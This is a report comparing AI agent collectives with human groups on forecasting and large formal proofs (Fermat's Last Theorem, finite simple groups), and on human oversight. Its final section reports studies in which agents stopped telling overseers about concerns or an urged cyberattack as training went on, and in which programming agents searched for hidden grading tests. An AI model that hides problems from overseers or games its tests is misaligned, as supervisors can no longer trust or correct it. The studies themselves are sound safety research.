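The organisations' main advantage was speed. With eight specialists, the model's score on a test of difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across 12 tests, however, a single agent that could produce as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. A nominal group, in which eight agents worked separately and a selection was then made from their answers, reached similar average scores, so interaction added little to the quality of the answers. But the organisation needed about a third of the single agent's estimated time and just over half of the nominal group's.

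Large numbers of AI agents, like large numbers of people, achieve even less without organisation. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The agents' joint answers were far less accurate than those of single leading models. Most posts got no reply, and agents rarely combined facts that others had posted, though they often did so correctly when they tried.

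### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model share the same training, so they may have more errors in common than people do. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, a summary of experiments by Anthropic, lists a tendency to make similar decisions as one of the agents' weaknesses. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, no number of copies would be worth more than about 1.1 independent judgments.

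The Avalon results suggest that copies are not identical in practice, because choosing among eight separate attempts would have gained nothing if all the attempts had been the same. But the rounding failure occurred in all ten teams, so running another team would not have exposed it. To learn how far copies share errors, an organiser has to test them on many questions with known answers, and the result may differ by subject.

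The correlation between forecasters' errors could determine whether a crowd of people or a group of AI copies forecasts better. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person's typical error is 1 and one AI agent's is 0.7, and that errors have a correlation of 0.3 among people and 0.9 among copies of the agent. The average forecast of a very large crowd then has a typical error of 0.55, compared with 0.66 for a very large number of copies. The crowd is more accurate, although each person is less accurate than the AI. But if a better model reduces the single agent's error to 0.5, the average of many copies has an error of 0.47, and adding more people of the same kind can't reduce the crowd's error that far.

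The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that AI agents face fewer of the difficulties of group work than people do, but that uniform groups settle on an answer too early. In their example, for decades most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, while a few dissenters kept alive the correct idea, a bacterial infection. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore recommend teams of AI agents that reason in different ways, though most of their evidence comes from human groups and mathematical models. A developer could combine models from several companies, but these may still share errors if they were trained on much the same text.

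### Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI have worked on the same proofs. Mathematicians can formalise a proof by rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995.

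In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a complete formal proof of the theorem, which dozens of its agents had written in 11 days. People guided the agents only by occasionally telling them what to prove next. Buzzard had £1 million in funding for five years and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The agents proved the whole theorem in 13 million lines of code.

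It is less clear which project was cheaper. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write. Those would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million that Anthropic later charged for Claude Fable 5.2. That excludes the text the agents read, which could easily cost more because agents reread their instructions and earlier work many times. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

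The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. It maps the statements the proof needs and how they depend on one another, and the agents used this map to choose what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the research group of two of the platform's developers, notes that people and agents can work on such a project in parallel.

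Formalisation suits groups unusually well because its parts can be worked on separately, and Lean can check each part before the others are finished. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a thousand agents later reproduced the proof. Anthropic says that formalising the theorem with the new model took 30 hours. If that was the same run, the work went about nine times as fast as in September, but with a better model as well as many more agents.

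Buzzard's project is unfinished. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that he also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to write a document that helps people explore the modern proof. The AI agents formalised an older version of the argument. Buzzard says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. The result does show how quickly AI can check thousands of pages of mathematics.

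### Checking a proof and finding one

The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger human achievement. A group describes the symmetries of an object, and the classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff formalised the whole proof in 24 days.

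The agents' 24 days can't be compared directly with the mathematicians' several decades, because the mathematicians had to find the proof, while the agents already had it. But the mathematicians also struggled to check the proof. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification complete in 1983, and that mathematicians closed an important gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of how such a collaboration works. Trust saves checking time but lets some errors through. Axiom's project found and resolved 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small ones, and produced a new result in group theory.

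The Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, offers a closer comparison because people have formalised it too. Fifteen people took six years to do so, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). A team at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick developed FormaTheoria, an AI system that formalised the theorem and three others in about seven months. The earlier human version may have helped the AI system, but the system also did more work.

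AI can also find new proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and one for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues report that the group behind the final Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. The difference between checking proofs and finding them matters for a fair comparison, even though AI can do both.

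### Matching AI's output

The claim that human collectives can compete with AI may mean that they can match its output, add something to it, or keep important decisions in human hands. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

AI can formalise mathematics much faster than people. Axiom's agents formalised the Feit–Thompson theorem in 24 days as part of a larger project. The 15 people who formalised the theorem alone took six years, and would have had to work about 91 times as fast to finish in 24 days. If each doubling of the team had added 58% to 74% to its output, as in open-source software, they would have needed a team of between 4,000 and 14,000 people. This estimate assumes that the work can be divided among that many people and that enough experts exist.

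On freelance projects, single professionals still beat the best agents more often than not. A human team with the right specialists could presumably do even better, though it would cost more. People are therefore safest competing on work that AI can't yet do well, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that this advantage may not last.

### Adding something to it

People can be worse than AI at a task and still improve the result if they have information it lacks or make different mistakes. In the invented forecasting contest, the better model's copies had a typical error of 0.47 and the human crowd had one of 0.55. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, a weighted average of their forecasts would have a typical error of 0.36. In experiments, however, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, so the gain depends on combining them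 well.

In the mathematical projects, people built Prove2Me, chose the goals and gave occasional directions. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors to Axiom's project. Even if all 31 had worked on it every day for 24 days, their work would total only about two person-years.

These contributions mattered, since the Fermat agents failed until they had a suitable platform. But the contributions came from small groups, and nothing suggests that a thousand people directing the agents would have done better than 31. AI agents can use what many people know without those people taking part. The large human collective had already contributed by writing the mathematics. The same is true of another Axiom project. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a formal version of a reference work on geometry, about 7,500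 pages long, that Johan de Jong started in 2005.

### Keeping decisions in human hands

A company's board can decide whether to build an airliner without being able to design one. Similarly, people could keep control of AI agents that work faster and better than they do, as long as they can tell what the agents are doing.

Formal proofs make the work of AI agents easy to check. At one line per second, a person would need about 450 eight-hour days to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. Lean checks the reasoning instead, so people only need to confirm that the agents proved the right statement from acceptable assumptions. Most decisions in a company or a government have no automatic checker. A supervisor with a thousand agents has less than 29 seconds for each of them in an eight-hour day. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that present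 institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

One remedy is the arrangement Garicano proposed for human firms, in which workers handle routine problems and pass the rest to their superiors. A few people could then supervise many agents, but only if the agents report what matters. Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents do so at different stages of their model's training. In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did. Early in training, agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but later they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a second scenario, other agents urged the tested agents to join a cyberattack. The tested agents kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any agent told the humans fell from 77% to zero.

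The agents usually recognised the problem even when they reported nothing. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, which would make the problem easier to fix, but they haven't tested that explanation. The model was much less capable than frontier models, so other models may behave differently.

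Results alone can also hide what agents did. Destefanis and Aste found that their programming agents looked for the hidden tests that would grade their work, although nobody had told them to. A supervisor who saw only the finished program would not have known this. When the researchers replaced the tests with empty decoys, agents still tried to reach them in four fifths of runs.

Careful oversight also takes time. If a project needs ten consecutive human approvals that each take a day, it will take at least ten days, however fast the agents are. More reviewers would help only if some approvals could happen at the same time. Anthropic expects some institutions to combine people and AI, and others to consist only of agents where that is faster or cheaper. An organisation that requires human approval may therefore keep control of its decisions but lose business to one that doesn't.
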